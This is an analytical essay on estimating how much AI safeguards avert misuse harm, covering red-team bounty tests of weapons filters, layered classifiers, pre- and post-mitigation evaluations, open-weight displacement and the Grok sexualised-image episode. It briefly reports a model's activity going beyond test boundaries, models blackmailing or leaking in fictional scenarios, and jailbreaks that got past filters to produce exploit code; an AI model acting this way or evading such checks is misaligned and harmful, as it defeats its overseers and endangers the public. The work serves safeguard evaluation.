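E(r) is easier to measure. Experts write a set of requests representing what an attacker would need to ask. A red team, which the developer pays to attack its safeguards, then tries to get the model to answer them. Each answer is scored from 0 (no help at all) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). Each tester's results form a curve of requests answered against hours spent. Clymer and colleagues recommend testers who are more skilled than the novices they represent, so that the measured delay is more likely to be too short than too long.

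The developer needs to test bans separately, because testers who kept getting banned would spend less time looking for weaknesses in the other safeguards. In the main test, the developer instead tells testers when they would have lost an account and adds a time penalty. A different team determines the size of that penalty by measuring how long a banned user takes to regain access.

The developer should also keep testing after release. Many more people then look for weaknesses, and some share what they find.

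### Where the assumptions fail

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind their formulas. They acknowledge that some are false, but argue that developers can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. This is harder for some assumptions than others.

The number of attempts is fixed, for example, but a model that cuts the time an attack takes from 40 weeks to 35 might lead people to try one who would not otherwise have considered it. If attempts rose to 1,500, harm with safeguards would be $22.5 million, and U would be $12.5 million instead of $5 million. A developer can guard against underestimating U by assuming a high number of attempts, but only if it assumes a lower number for the world without the model.

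The model also affects risk only by saving attackers time. This leaves out help that makes each attack more damaging, and cases where attackers use the saved time to launch more attacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has described typical cyberattackers using saved time this way.

Another assumption is that attackers make the same requests, in the same order, with or without safeguards. A real attacker could skip a request that the safeguards block and look up the answer in a textbook. The true delay would then be shorter than E(r), so the safeguards would look more effective than they are.

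Another assumption is that attempts are independent. But if one person finds and publishes a way past the safeguards, the delay shrinks for everyone. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that this happens on 1 January and the developer can't repair the safeguards. Expected annual harm is then 0.9 × $15 million + 0.1 × $40 million, or $17.5 million. The average rises only a little, but harm would be $40 million in about one year out of ten.

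In Clymer and colleagues' illustrative simulation of this kind of collapse, the risk takes three months to cross the acceptable level, because attackers still need time to finish. A developer that can repair its safeguards or restrict access within a month would therefore act in time. But attackers who are far along finish sooner. In the running example, someone 30 weeks into a 35-week attempt has made six-sevenths of the requests. Without safeguards, the rest would take less than a week and a half.

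The time-cost model fits cyberattacks worst. It assumes that attempts last at least two weeks and that attackers gain nothing from making more than a fixed number of requests per day. Both assumptions are plausible for a novice in a laboratory, who must act on each answer before asking the next question. But GPT-6.2 Astra typically broke into AISI's hardest test network in about 15 hours, with no person to slow it down. Clymer and colleagues say their argument is hard to make when a few requests can cause serious harm, and they leave fast-moving threats to future work.

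The calculation is presented as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but it is useful for showing which inputs matter. Even an imperfect filter can avert most of the harm from a slow attack by impatient people, but the delay it causes helps much less against a fast attack or a very determined attacker.

### Layers and common failures

Developers rarely rely on a single safeguard. Bengio and colleagues describe a strategy called defence in depth, in which safeguards in training, in the finished product and in monitoring after release each catch some of what the others miss. Society's defences form a final layer.

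How much a second layer adds depends on whether it fails on the same requests as the first:

share past both = share past layer 1 × share of those that also get past layer 2

Suppose each of two safeguards stops 90% of dangerous requests. If they fail independently, 10% get past the first and 10% of those get past the second, so 1% get through. If they fail on exactly the same requests, 10% get through and the second safeguard adds no protection.

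Attacker skill can act as a confounder, making two safeguards more likely to fail on the same requests. Suppose 10% of dangerous requests come from skilled attackers, and each safeguard misses 82% of these but only 2% of the rest. Each safeguard then stops 90% of dangerous requests overall. Even if the two fail independently within each group, about 6.8% of requests get past both, nearly seven times the 1% predicted by multiplying their overall miss rates.

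In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic measured how much the errors of real filters overlap. They compared three filters on about 7,000 exchanges in which testers had tried to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Two were separate language models that read the conversation. The third was a linear probe, a simple calculation on the protected model's internal activity as it writes.

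The two language models' scores correlated more closely with each other than the probe's scores did with the larger model's. Averaging the two language models' scores improved only modestly on either alone, while averaging the probe's score with the larger model's worked much better. This is expected, because the probe uses different evidence and so is less likely to make the same errors. However, all three filters learned from similar training data, so they may still miss some of the same attacks. The researchers also used a fixed set of past attacks, so they did not test how well the combination would work against people trying to defeat it.

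A second filter adds protection only if it can catch what the first one misses. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues designed for everyday use, a probe checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a language model for a closer check, so anything dangerous that the probe misses goes through. If two filters each independently catch 90% of dangerous requests, and the system blocks only what both catch, it stops 81%, fewer than either filter alone. This design saves computation. To limit the danger, the probe passes on far more traffic than the system finally blocks, about 5.5% compared with 0.05%.

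Safeguards are also less effective against attackers who can try repeatedly. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers allowed ten tries at prompt injection, which uses inputs designed to circumvent safeguards, succeeded about half the time against major models released up to July 2025. If every try had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7%, so the safeguard would stop about 93% of tries but only about half of the attackers who try ten times. To interpret a claim that a filter "stops 90%", readers therefore need to know whether the figure refers to requests or people.

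### How well current filters work

Cunningham and colleagues tested four generations of Anthropic's filters by paying people to find weaknesses in them. The testers tried to get answers to eight questions about dangerous weapons. The researchers recorded a high-risk vulnerability when a single method got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

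| Filter system | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Judges question and answer together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two language models in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then language model | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

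The newest system had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per query and cost far less to run. Nobody found a method that got answers to all eight questions at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

The improvement in robustness is less certain than the saving in cost. If the newest system were as easy to defeat as the last generation, chance would produce a result at least this favourable about 15% of the time. The researchers also changed the questions and payments between rounds, and the systems protected different Claude models. Experts working outside the main programme found methods that worked across the questions against the version with two language models in sequence, though this took substantial effort.

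These tests also give a rough estimate of the delay in the time-cost model. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the newest system, or about 43 forty-hour weeks, and found one high-risk vulnerability. With only one success, the true average time per discovery could plausibly be as short as eight weeks. The person who succeeded needed 30 hours, and a real attacker could share such a discovery with others.

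The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 that ended on 1 January 2026. It measures how often the filter would interrupt users, not how much misuse it would prevent. Some flagged requests may have been dangerous, and others were probably harmless.

A stricter filter may prevent more harm, but it also blocks more legitimate work, especially in biology. When a filter on Claude Fable 5 flagged a biology question as risky, it switched the user to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a later update cut these switches by about 85% in the company's tests. So most of the earlier switches probably affected questions that the company was willing to let the stronger model answer, such as requests to explain symptoms or laboratory results.

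Results for one company's weapons filters do not carry over to other products or other harms. *Online Harms AI Audit* describes tests of four popular chatbots in May and June 2026, covering seven kinds of harm in Canada's online safety law. In about a third of the attacks, a chatbot produced harmful content or helped to produce it. On one request put to all four, Gemini supplied harmful content, Claude refused every version, Meta's chatbot blocked the conversation before it began, and ChatGPT fell in between. *Artificial Intelligence*, from the US Government Accountability Office, reports that the agency was also able to overcome the safeguards on four of the most widely used AI platforms in spring 2026.

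### Testing one model with and without safeguards

An attack on a safeguarded model can fail because the safeguards worked or because the model could not have helped anyway. To find out which, researchers can test the same model with its safeguards on and off. This test comes closest to the intervention in the causal model because it changes the safeguards while keeping capability the same.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that companies should publish safety test results for both the pre-mitigation and post-mitigation versions of a model. They define the pre-mitigation version as one that refuses nothing. Developers often train a model to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests at the same time, so someone may have to build this version, known as a "helpful-only" model, specifically for the test.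 The two tests have four possible combinations of results.

| | Safeguarded version reliably refuses | Safeguarded version often complies |
|---|---|---|
| Unguarded version lacks dangerous capabilities | Probably safe to release, even with public weights | May be safe now, but more capable successors will need better safeguards |
| Unguarded version has dangerous capabilities | May be safe to offer through a controlled service, but the company must protect the weights | Unsafe to release in any form until the safeguards improve |

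A model needs to be tested both with and without its safeguards. Testing only the unguarded version can't show whether safeguards make a dangerous model safe to offer through a controlled service. The unguarded test is still needed to estimate how much harm could follow if someone stole the weights or got past the safeguards. Testing only the safeguarded version can also cause needless alarm, because a model that agrees to every dangerous request does little damage if its answers are useless.

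Bowen and colleagues tried the approach on four models from 2024. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated capability with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that the models almost never refused. To measure willingness to help, they turned questions from the same set into open-ended requests and kept 39 that a safety filter classified as unsafe.

| Model | Accuracy on chemistry questions | Dangerous requests answered |
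|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | about 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

GPT-4o and o1 had about the same chemistry knowledge, so a capability test alone would have missed the large difference in their refusals. Even with only 39 requests, the gap between 50% and 10–15% is probably real, but smaller gaps could be due to chance. The results show how readily the models helped when asked directly, but not how well their safeguards would resist a determined attacker.

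The verdict on each model also depends on what level of accuracy counts as dangerous. If 60% is too high, GPT-4o and o1 both have dangerous capabilities, and only o1 has strong enough refusals to compensate. If anything up to 80% is acceptable, none of the four models is dangerous, and GPT-4o's weak refusals are mainly a concern for its successors. The test doesn't show how much real harm corresponds to either threshold.

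Bowen and colleagues argue that evaluations should help companies and governments to plan, as well as show that a model is safe. For instance, evaluations can show whether safeguards will be ready for the next model. This is a reply to the objection that a company needs only one good argument for safety, either that the unguarded model can't do anything dangerous or that the safeguards hold. Testing the model both with and without safeguards is also necessary to measure averted harm, which is the difference in harm between the two versions.

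The difference between the two test results can mislead because both results tend to be too low. Testers may fail to bring out everything the unguarded model can do, and they may miss ways past the safeguards. In the running example, suppose testers correctly measured the unguarded success rate as 4% but missed some weaknesses in the safeguards and measured the safeguarded rate as 1.1% instead of 1.5%. They would credit the safeguards with averting $29 million instead of $25 million. If they also measured the unguarded rate too low, as 3%, the figure would be $19 million.

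### What companies now report

In early 2025 Bowen and colleagues found that companies rarely reported testing their models both with and without safeguards. OpenAI had done so for o1. Google had reported only on the safeguarded version of Gemini 1.5. Anthropic had tested a "low-refusal" version of its models but had not stated how often it still refused. DeepSeek had published no safety evaluation of its V3 model. Most outside evaluators could test only the safeguarded versions.

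The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that helps developers of the most advanced models comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to send the EU's AI Office a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and the risk with the model "fully elicited", which means that testers have tried to bring out everything it can do. They also agree to test their safeguards against deliberate attacks, consider how likely the safeguards are to become less effective, and give some independent evaluators the model version with the fewest safeguards. The public may see much less, because the code requires companies to publish only summaries, and only where needed to assess or reduce the risk.

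According to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in 2026 to give US government evaluators models with few or no guardrails, and OpenAI and Anthropic had accepted similar terms in 2024.

Testing without safeguards carries risk. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that, during cybersecurity tests, two outside partners had found incidents where a model's activity went beyond the intended boundaries. It attributed the incidents to how the tests were set up and controlled, combined with the models' growing capabilities.

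Some companies now release the same model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Fable is open to the general public and blocks risky tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of these restrictions for vetted users. Anthropic states which version it used in each evaluation, and outside testers examined versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both.

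Mythos still has some safeguards, however. Anthropic says in one passage that it has none, but elsewhere that it has more permissive ones, and in tests it refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. Tests of a separate helpful-only version come closest to measuring harm potential. Anthropic used that version, for example, to check whether the model could run campaigns to manipulate public opinion. It scored within the range that Anthropic associates with a higher level of risk, but the company called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people.

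Fable and Mythos have identical weights, but comparing misuse of the two would not isolate the effect of Anthropic's safeguards, because their users also differ. Anthropic vets Mythos users before giving them access, so they may attempt misuse less often than the general public, even though the model would give them more help with it. Vetting would then be a confounder that could make the safeguards look useless or even harmful.

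## When capability and safeguards affect each other

In the simple causal model, capability and safeguards are independent. In practice, developers add safeguards because an AI model has become more capable, and they release some capable models only because the safeguards exist. Safeguards on one model can also shift misuse to others. These links can make a working safeguard look harmful, or more useful than it is.

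### Capability thresholds

Many AI companies have published policies that tie safeguards to capability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares those of twelve developers. Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger protection. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Nine policies, though not all the same nine, set conditions for halting a planned release if the safeguards are not ready.

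Such a policy adds an arrow to the causal graph, from capability to safeguards. The arrow's reliability depends on how firmly the company has committed itself. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. Ideally, a policy would state how strong a model's safeguards must be at each level of risk. But most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. So an outsider can't confidently predict a model's safeguards from its capability.

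Some thresholds also mix capability with safeguards. Microsoft's lowest risk level for these weapons covers a model that either doesn't respond to relevant questions or gives only public information. On a literal reading, a very capable model that reliably refuses would count as low risk, so its capability would not trigger further safeguards.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, largely because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, the company gave access to large technology and security firms and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, according to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*. The model's capability had led to a safeguard, a strict limit on access. But Anthropic stated that its formal scaling policy had not required the decision,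 so a causal graph based only on written thresholds would have omitted the arrow from capability to safeguards.

The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation that, before a general release, it needed to develop better safeguards to "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs". Anthropic planned to try these safeguards on a less dangerous model.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes as the company's first Mythos-level model for the general public. Its filters switched users to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, and vetted partners received the less restricted Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic considered the safeguards strong enough partly because more than 1,000 hours of testing in a public bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak, a single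 method that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. However, AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test.

Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best general model before Mythos Preview, had no safeguards that blocked cybersecurity requests. Fable 5 is more capable and better guarded, so a comparison of misuse between the two models would reflect differences in both capability and safeguards.

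### Confounding by indication

In the running example, harm is $10 million with the unguarded weak model and $15 million with the guarded capable one. Comparing the two makes safeguards seem to add $5 million of harm, when they prevent $25 million. In medicine, this is called confounding by indication. In Hernán and Robins's example, doctors prescribe aspirin more often to people with heart disease, who are also more likely to have a stroke. People who take aspirin could therefore have more strokes than people who don't, even if aspirin prevents strokes. Capability corresponds to heart disease, because it is both a reason to add safeguards and a cause of harm.

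The usual remedy is to compare treated and untreated cases with the same level of the confounder. Suppose there are 20 models, and most of the capable ones have safeguards while most of the weak ones don't. The figures below are the yearly harm associated with each model.

| | Unguarded | Guarded |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 9 models, $10 million each | 1 model, $10 million |
| Capable | 1 model, $40 million | 9 models, $15 million each |
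| Average | $13 million | $14.5 million |

On average, the guarded models are associated with $1.5 million more harm than the unguarded ones. But among weak models there is no difference, and among capable models the guarded ones are associated with $25 million less.

This correction relies entirely on the one capable model that lacks safeguards. If every company guarded every capable model, released models would provide no data on capable models without safeguards. The one unguarded model may also be unusual in other ways, since a company that skips safeguards may attract different users. Testing one model with and without its safeguards avoids this problem because the tester decides which version has them.

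Because capability also affects safeguards, it has more than one effect on harm. With safeguards held off, the effect is $30 million. Statisticians call this a controlled direct effect because safeguards, a variable between capability and harm, are held fixed. If capable models always get safeguards, the total effect is only $5 million.

The total effect better predicts how the next release will affect harm if the company keeps its policy. The direct effect is more relevant to deciding whether to weaken the policy, or to estimating how much damage could follow if someone stole the model's weights. So a series of capable models that each caused little additional harm would not show that the safeguards were unnecessary.

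### Do more capable models have stronger safeguards?

If capability reliably led to safeguards, more capable models should be harder to misuse. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this indirectly in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, as part of an audit of safety benchmarks. They measured capability with two tests of academic knowledge. They also measured how well models resisted 50 forbidden requests written in the style of known jailbreaks, and how often models avoided blackmail or leaking information in fictional scenarios. The fictional scenarios concern misconduct by the model itself, so they bear less directly on misuse.

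The table gives rank correlations between capability and safety. A value of +1 would mean that the models rank in the same order on both, and −1 would mean that one order is the reverse of the other.

| Correlation of capability with | Original models | Expanded set | Average within companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting jailbreaks | +0.08 (21 models) | +0.34 (41 models) | +0.26 |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) | −0.14 |

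In the expanded set, more capable models resisted jailbreaks somewhat better, with a 95% interval for the correlation from 0.03 to 0.60. Capability's negative correlation with blackmail and leaks became much weaker. Chance could explain both changes between the original and expanded sets. Correlations across small sets of models are especially unreliable. In the same audit, two safety benchmarks appeared to trade off across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18 models.

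The company that made a model seemed to matter more. After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found differences between companies with an effect size of 0.57 for jailbreaks and 0.34 for blackmail and leaks. The scale runs from 0, where safety doesn't differ by company, to 1, where the company accounts for all the variation. Within companies, the correlation between capability and safety was sometimes positive and sometimes negative. One would expect this pattern if safeguards depended heavily on each company's choices, but differences in training could also produce it.

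Wang and colleagues say none of this is causal. Tests of academic knowledge may miss the ability to carry out tasks, each company contributed only a few models, and some companies' models covered a narrow range of capability, which makes any real relationship harder to see. The researchers also didn't change any model's capability or safeguards, so the correlations could reflect a company's general approach rather than an effect of one on the other.

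A model can get a good safety score without having strong safeguards. AgentHarm, one benchmark in the audit, measures how much of a harmful task a model completes, so a model that attempts the task and fails counts as safe.

The correlation between capability and safety can depend on whether researchers compare similar models or very different ones. In *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026), 15 models advised people whose circumstances, such as war or statelessness, limited their options. Claude Opus 4.8's advice was easier to act on than Claude Sonnet 4.6's (3.63 out of 5 against 2.92) but no safer (2.86 against 2.95). Across all 15 models, however, the weakest gave the least safe advice.

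### When better safeguards lead to riskier releases

Safeguards can also determine whether a company releases a model. Suppose the company in the running example would have kept offering the weak model if it had not developed good safeguards. Releasing the stronger model with safeguards then raises harm from $10 million to $15 million, even though the safeguards work exactly as before.

Whether developing safeguards reduces harm therefore depends on what the company would have done otherwise. Let q be the probability that it would have released the capable model unguarded, and assume it would otherwise have offered only the weak one. Then

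change in harm = 15 − [40q + 10(1 − q)] = 5 − 30q

in millions of dollars a year. Harm falls if q is greater than one-sixth and rises if q is smaller.

Anthropic had held back Mythos Preview until it had better safeguards, so q was probably low for a general release of a similar model. By this calculation, releasing Fable 5 more likely raised than lowered the harm from misuse of Anthropic's models. The calculation leaves out the model's benefits, including its use in research and ordinary software work, so it doesn't show that the release was a mistake.

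Economists have studied a similar problem with cars. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*, Peltzman (1975) examined safety devices that US law required. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without them. Peltzman found no fall in total deaths and argued that drivers had responded by taking more risks, which is called risk compensation. Data over time suggested that the devices saved some car occupants but led to more pedestrian deaths.

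Later evidence suggests that risk compensation can range from negligible to complete. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that seat belts reduced total deaths, though by less than the US government had estimated, and found no significant evidence that belts made people drive more carelessly. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, which suggested that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips.

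Like the driver, an AI company gains from going faster while other people bear much of the danger. It would compensate completely for better safeguards if it always used up a fixed allowance of risk. Suppose it accepts $5 million of added harm a year. The capable model would add $30 million without safeguards, and current safeguards remove five-sixths of that. If better safeguards removed eleven-twelfths, the model would add only $2.5 million. The company could then release a model that would add $60 million without safeguards, bringing the added harm back to $5 million. Users would get a better model, but potential victims would be no safer. They would also lose more if the safeguards failed, because total harm would rise to $70 million a year instead of $40 million.

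### Safety in a race

Competition gives companies another reason to trade safety for speed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams racing to build the first transformative AI system. The model concerns a disaster caused by the AI system itself rather than by misuse, but the incentives are similar.

Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so each unit of safety lowers performance by one unit. The winner's system works safely with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. Teams value winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures enmity.

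Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the rival can win by choosing a level just below s − Δ. The rival's expected payoff would be about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it let the leader win. The leader can therefore deter the rival only if

s ≤ Δ/e

With a lead of 0.3 and complete enmity (e = 1), the leader can adopt a safety level of only 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can adopt a safety level of 0.6. A lead at least as large as e allows perfect safety, so in this model close races between hostile teams are the most dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues also find that additional teams can raise the danger, and that teams take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities.

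These results depend on safety always reducing performance and on the winner taking everything. Neither assumption fits commercial AI models very well. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never triggered the switch to a weaker model, so the safeguards had little effect on most users, though they affected biologists and security researchers more. Safeguards also allowed the company to sell the model to the public. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) accepts that competition can lead companies to invest too little in safety. But it argues that customers, legal liability and regulation give companies reasons to invest more, and that companies can cooperate when they trust one another and share the benefits.

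AI companies show signs of both cooperation and competitive pressure. After the Fable release, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to rate the severity of jailbreaks. However, Stelling and colleagues found that several companies' policies measure risk relative to competitors, which could weaken standards across the industry. For example, if one company released the capable model without safeguards, harm would already be $40 million, and a second company could argue that an identical release would add no harm. OpenAI avoids this problem in its threshold for biological and chemical weapons by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021.

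### Displacement to other models

The second company's argument assumes that attackers would simply use whichever model lets them. Displacement is misuse that moves to another model or product when one has safeguards. If a share d of the harm that safeguards block moves to an equally capable unguarded model, then

harm averted overall = harm blocked × (1 − d)

In the running example, safeguards block $25 million of harm. If 40% of it ($10 million) moves elsewhere, the safeguards avert only $15 million, and total harm is $25 million. But the company's own records would show only the $15 million of harm through its model, the same as if nothing had moved.

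Displacement is rarely complete for ordinary crime. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder to commit. Crime moved elsewhere in 26% of the observations, but in 27% the benefits spread beyond the project's target. When crime did move, it tended to cancel only part of the gain. These figures may be too optimistic for AI, because switching to another chatbot is much easier than finding a new place to burgle. Running a large open-weight model takes more skill or money than switching chatbots, though online hosting services make it easier.

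A dispute over Fable 5 shows how much displacement depends on the task. Three days after the release, the US government restricted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls. It had learned that Amazon researchers could get past Fable's safeguards to make it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that all eight other models Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration exploit.

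If so, blocking this method would prevent little harm, because anyone stopped by Fable could use a weaker model. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, though its claim was specific enough for others to check. It suspended both models for all users because it couldn't verify their nationality. On 1 July it restored Fable with a new classifier, which blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. The draft system for rating jailbreaks accounts for displacement, since one of its four criteria is how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools.

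Some capable substitutes have almost no working safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive cybersecurity or risky biology tasks in tests by the non-profit SaferAI. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, occasionally refused, but a few repeated attempts got past these refusals. One long simulated attack cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek and $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, although Opus got further.

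Attackers already use such tools. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers found open-source AI agents in an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government. This doesn't show displacement, because the attackers may never have tried a guarded model.

### The open-weight lag

Displacement matters most once an unguarded model can match the guarded one. The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a given capability level and an open-weight model reaching it.

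For cybersecurity, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months in mid-2026, compared with six to ten months for models released from January to September 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February on short tasks, but only Opus 4.5 from the previous November on AISI's cyber ranges. In October, Lee and Barry of the research group Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using an index that combines several cyber benchmarks.

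The lag in general capability appears shorter. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months for January to May 2026. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

All these figures depend on the test used. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of eight to ten months on benchmarks with private questions but only four to six on public ones, so public tests may make open models look closer than they are. Safeguards can also distort the comparison. GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 on a test of finding known software flaws, but if Fable's safeguards were on, its score would reflect what they blocked as well as what the model could do.

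In the running example, safeguards on the capable model avert $25 million of harm a year. Suppose an equally capable open-weight model then appears and everyone the safeguards had blocked switches to it at once. If it appears six to seven months later, the safeguards would avert about $12.5 million to $14.6 million in total. If it appears 93 days later, they would avert about $6.4 million. After the switch, harm would run at $40 million a year regardless of the original model's safeguards.

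Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that powerful hacking capabilities can no longer be restricted to harmless users. This may be true of any particular capability after a few months. But the best closed models keep improving, and as long as open models lag behind them, safeguards can keep the latest advances from attackers. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed US models. AISI warns that past lags don't show whether open models will match the unusually large advances of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as quickly as they matched earlier ones.

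A delay is more valuable if defenders use it. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for people with access to the best closed systems. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to the makers of critical software for this purpose. If defenders halved the damage from each successful attack before the open model arrived, annual harm after its arrival would be $20 million instead of $40 million.

But fixing software can also help attackers. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. It did so after the fixes became public but before users received the update.

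Developers can influence the length of the lag. Z.ai initially gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 because of its hacking skill, although by October Epoch AI counted it as an open-weight model. Anthropic tries to prevent distillation, in which competitors train models on Fable's answers, partly because they could release the resulting models without adequate safeguards. A general release gives competitors more opportunity for distillation than a restricted one, so it could shorten how long the model's own safeguards are useful.

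## What deployed systems show about harm that happened

Records from deployed systems show what people who wanted to cause harm did with the skills, materials and patience they had, whereas experiments show what volunteers and testers can do with a model. These records are the only direct evidence of harm that happened, but they are incomplete, and the amount missing varies between companies and over time.

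### What the records miss

Much harm goes unreported. Someone who loses money to a fraudulent email rarely knows whether a model wrote it, and a company may prefer not to disclose a break-in.

How much misuse an AI company detects also depends on how closely it monitors for it. In the running example, 15 attacks a year succeed when the capable model has safeguards. If the company learns of three of them one year, then improves its monitoring and learns of nine the next, recorded misuse triples while harm stays at $15 million. A company that doesn't monitor will record no misuse, so a long list of banned accounts can be a sign of good monitoring.

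The harm that safeguards prevent can't be observed directly, because the 25 attacks they stop in the example have no victims and produce no reports. Counting refused requests doesn't measure it either, because a person who was refused might have failed anyway or found another way to succeed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-run propaganda operation in the Central African Republic that asked Claude to name real people as militants, so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead, so we can't tell from this case whether the refusal protected anyone.

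Even a well-documented attack doesn't show that it would have failed without the model. In the example, 10 of the 15 successes would have happened anyway.

### The Grok images

In December 2025 and January 2026, the safeguards on one AI image generator and access to it changed within days, while the generator itself probably changed little. Researchers call such an episode a natural experiment, because an event they did not arrange changes one cause while others stay roughly the same.

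The generator was part of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. Desmarais reports in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* that xAI had introduced the generator the previous summer with a "spicy mode" for adult content. In late December, users began asking Grok's public account on X to alter photos of real women and children to undress them or pose them sexually, and Grok posted the results publicly. On 31 December Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini, and interest surged.

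*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk promoted it and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, about 14 times as many. Three organisations estimated how many of Grok's images were sexualised or showed people in little clothing.

| Organisation | Dates of images | What it counted | Share |
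|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December–1 January | People in minimal attire | About half |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December–8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | About 65% |
| The New York Times | 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| AI Forensics | 13–14 January | People in minimal attire | Below 10% |

The estimates differ partly because they use different definitions. The Times used one AI model to find women in 525,000 images and another to judge whether the images were sexual, and its journalists checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which researches online abuse, found 101 sexualised images of children in a random sample of 20,000 images and estimated from this that Grok had produced more than 23,000 such images.

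Even the lowest estimate, 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, implies a large rise in abuse. If all 311,762 earlier images had been sexualised, the number would still have risen nearly sixfold.

X then restricted the generator. On 8 January it limited image creation to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. On 14 January it announced measures to stop Grok's account from producing images of real people in revealing clothing. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports the fall from about half of sampled images to below 10% and attributes it to safeguards on X.

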